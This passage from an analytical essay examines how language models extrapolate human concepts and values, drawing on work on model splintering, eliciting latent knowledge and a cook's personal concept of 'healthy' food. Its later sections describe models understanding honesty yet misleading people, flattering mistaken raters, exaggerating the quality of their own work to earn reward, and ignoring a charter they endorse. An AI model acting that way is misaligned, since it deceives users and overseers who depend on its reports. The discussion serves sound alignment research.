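In some new situations, the person doesn't know the right label either. This happens when the concepts on which they built their goals break down, which Armstrong calls model splintering. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, gives an example from physics. When physicists stopped believing in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, they kept results that had relied on it, but they had to find a new framework and extend those results into it.

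In *Robert Miles's Shortform*, Miles (2022) argues that people's values determine how they extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He was responding to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center on getting a model to reveal what it knows. The report's standard question is whether a diamond is still in its vault, which a model might know even when the camera has been fooled. Part of the appeal was that a system would need to learn only human concepts, because people could ask it factual questions about a plan and then judge the plan by their own values. But in a strange enough situation, people revise their concepts according to what they care about, so Miles concluded that labels on factual questions alone can't teach a system to extend those concepts far beyond the examples.

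In reply, Steiner compared this to attempts to define what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The right definition there also depends on what people want to use it for. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) had made the more general point that a set of concepts for describing the world is good only relative to someone's values.

A longer post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, develops the argument with an example. The organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organizers could sensibly have extended the distinction to cover this pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes.

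The post's discussion adds a case in which surgery turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. The post's author argues that a system has to know what people value about dogs and diamonds to know that the change matters only for the dog.

Commenters mainly replied that the system could answer "ambiguous" and choose only plans that leave the diamond clearly safe, or that it could detect that licences and experience had always gone together in its examples and decline to judge a pilot who had only one. The author agreed that the system should recognize unfamiliar cases, but thought that this too required values, because every new case differs from the examples in some way and the system has to identify which differences matter. The author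 also conceded that people learn one another's concepts from a few examples, and that the post had not proved its conclusion.

Miles is probably right that values come into it, but little knowledge of them may be needed. For the dog, it is enough to know that people who ask about an animal's health want it to go on living, and the rest is biology. The labels don't have to supply this knowledge, contrary to what the longer post assumes, because a language model has been trained on what millions of people say they care about.

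The cook can test the idea on a small scale. Suppose a shop sells meat grown from cells, with four ingredients. Her examples don't settle whether it is healthy in her sense. If she avoids packaged food because she wants to know what is in her food, she might accept it. If she avoids it because she likes old ways of cooking, she probably wouldn't. She could give one model only her labels and another her labels and her reason, then compare how they sort such foods. She should include some foods she can't decide about, for which the best response would be to ask her.

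### Values that most people share

Developers usually want a model to have values that are much more common than the cook's idea of "healthy". Pretraining text is full of people discussing honesty, for example, so a model may need very little help to identify that concept. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that such values may be among the easier ones to teach, since the model only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents in detail. Results on disagreement cases would then make these values look harder to teach than they are, because the model's first guess is wrong in every such case.

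The study by Wynn and colleagues gives some support for this. When they had nine language models choose the actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that people and AI systems must align how they represent a situation before they can align values, but it likewise acknowledges that current training methods work where the two already share a representation.

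A strong prior can also make up for poor examples. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes training pictures in which every husky stands on snow. The rules "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "white pixels in the bottom half" fit these pictures equally well. Anyone who knew about dogs would choose the first rule, but a simple image classifier may learn the second and then fail to recognize a husky on grass.

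The same strength works against people whose concept is unusual. Suppose 19 out of 20 people use "honest" in the common way, so the odds for the common meaning start at 19 to 1. Suppose also that each label that contradicts the common meaning multiplies the odds against it by 19, as the cook's pork belly did. After one contrary label, a Bayesian learner is evenly split between the two meanings, and after two it favours the unusual one by 19 to 1. This suits someone with the unusual meaning, but someone who uses the word in the common way and mislabels one example will also leave the learner evenly split.

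A learner that started at 361 to 1 would still favour the common meaning by 19 to 1 after one mistaken label, but the twentieth person would have to give three contrary labels instead of two before it favoured her meaning. If none of her examples contradicted the common meaning, neither learner would discover hers. Results averaged over all 20 people would hardly show this problem, because a learner that ignored the examples would still have the right meaning for 19 of the 20.

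Language models may well be closer to the second learner than the first. Their default answers tend to be more uniform than people's, and they predict common preferences better than rare ones. Training a model to see similarities as people do on average could make this worse. The raters in the study by Wynn and colleagues were all English-speaking internet users from the United States.

Some concepts may be common where they are used but hard to convey elsewhere. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim describes the Korean concept of *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and always takes time to grow. She would have to tell a listener a lot about Korean culture to explain it properly. Models have probably read enough about *jeong* to use the word sensibly. A small community that writes little online has the same difficulty conveying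 its concepts, but models have little text to learn them from.

For values, though, it isn't always a fault if the model resists a personal meaning. A cook should be able to redefine "healthy" for her own recipes. But a salesman who teaches a model that hiding defects from buyers counts as "honest" is changing how it treats other people, so a developer may want the model to keep the common meaning even after many consistent examples. A test on personal concepts counts every such refusal as an error. Whether it is an error depends on who has the right to decide what the word means, and a test with the cook's recipes doesn't cover that question because nobody disputes that the recipes are hers.

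### Understanding a value without acting on it

A model could sort honest statements from misleading ones without error and still mislead people when it acts, just as a swindler may understand honesty as well as anyone. There are already milder examples. Models that inferred what simulated travellers wanted didn't always use it in their recommendations, and a model trained on 2% contrary examples endorsed its charter while mostly ignoring it. A perfect score on the cook's test would therefore be no evidence about what a model will pursue.

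In Steiner's three-part design, the gap is much smaller because the system pursues whatever its classifier labels as good. A language model has no such fixed connection between its answers about a concept and its actions. Steiner came to see connecting a concept to actions as a separate unsolved problem. A system with a human-like concept of goodness might try to imitate human decisions, produce as much goodness as possible, or follow some process, and having the concept doesn't determine which.

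The gap may be widest for the values that are easiest to understand. Forethought suggests that a model could learn most of the values its developers describe but make exceptions where breaking them often earned a reward, and gives honesty as an example. A model learns the concept of honesty in pretraining with almost no extra effort. Later training may then teach it to make exceptions, because it may score better if it exaggerates the quality of its work or agrees with raters who hold strong but mistaken opinions.

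A failure on the test is more informative than a success. If a model can't identify which meals the cook means after she has given it good examples and a clear definition, it can't reliably aim at those meals either. Repeating dinners she has liked might still satisfy her for a while, but only until she wanted something new. If the model could detect when it was uncertain, checking with her could also make up for some of its misunderstanding.

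She can measure part of the gap by testing choices as well as labels. Suppose the model labels 16 of 20 disagreement meals as she would. She then asks it to plan 20 dinners, each time offering one of those meals and an alternative on which her concept and the usual one give opposite answers. If it chooses as she would only nine times, it labeled at least seven meals correctly but then chose wrongly. She could make the test harder by having the alternative cost less or take less time to cook. Even then, the model's training probably never rewarded it for serving her the wrong dinner, but it may well have rewarded the model for exaggerating when it reports on its own work.
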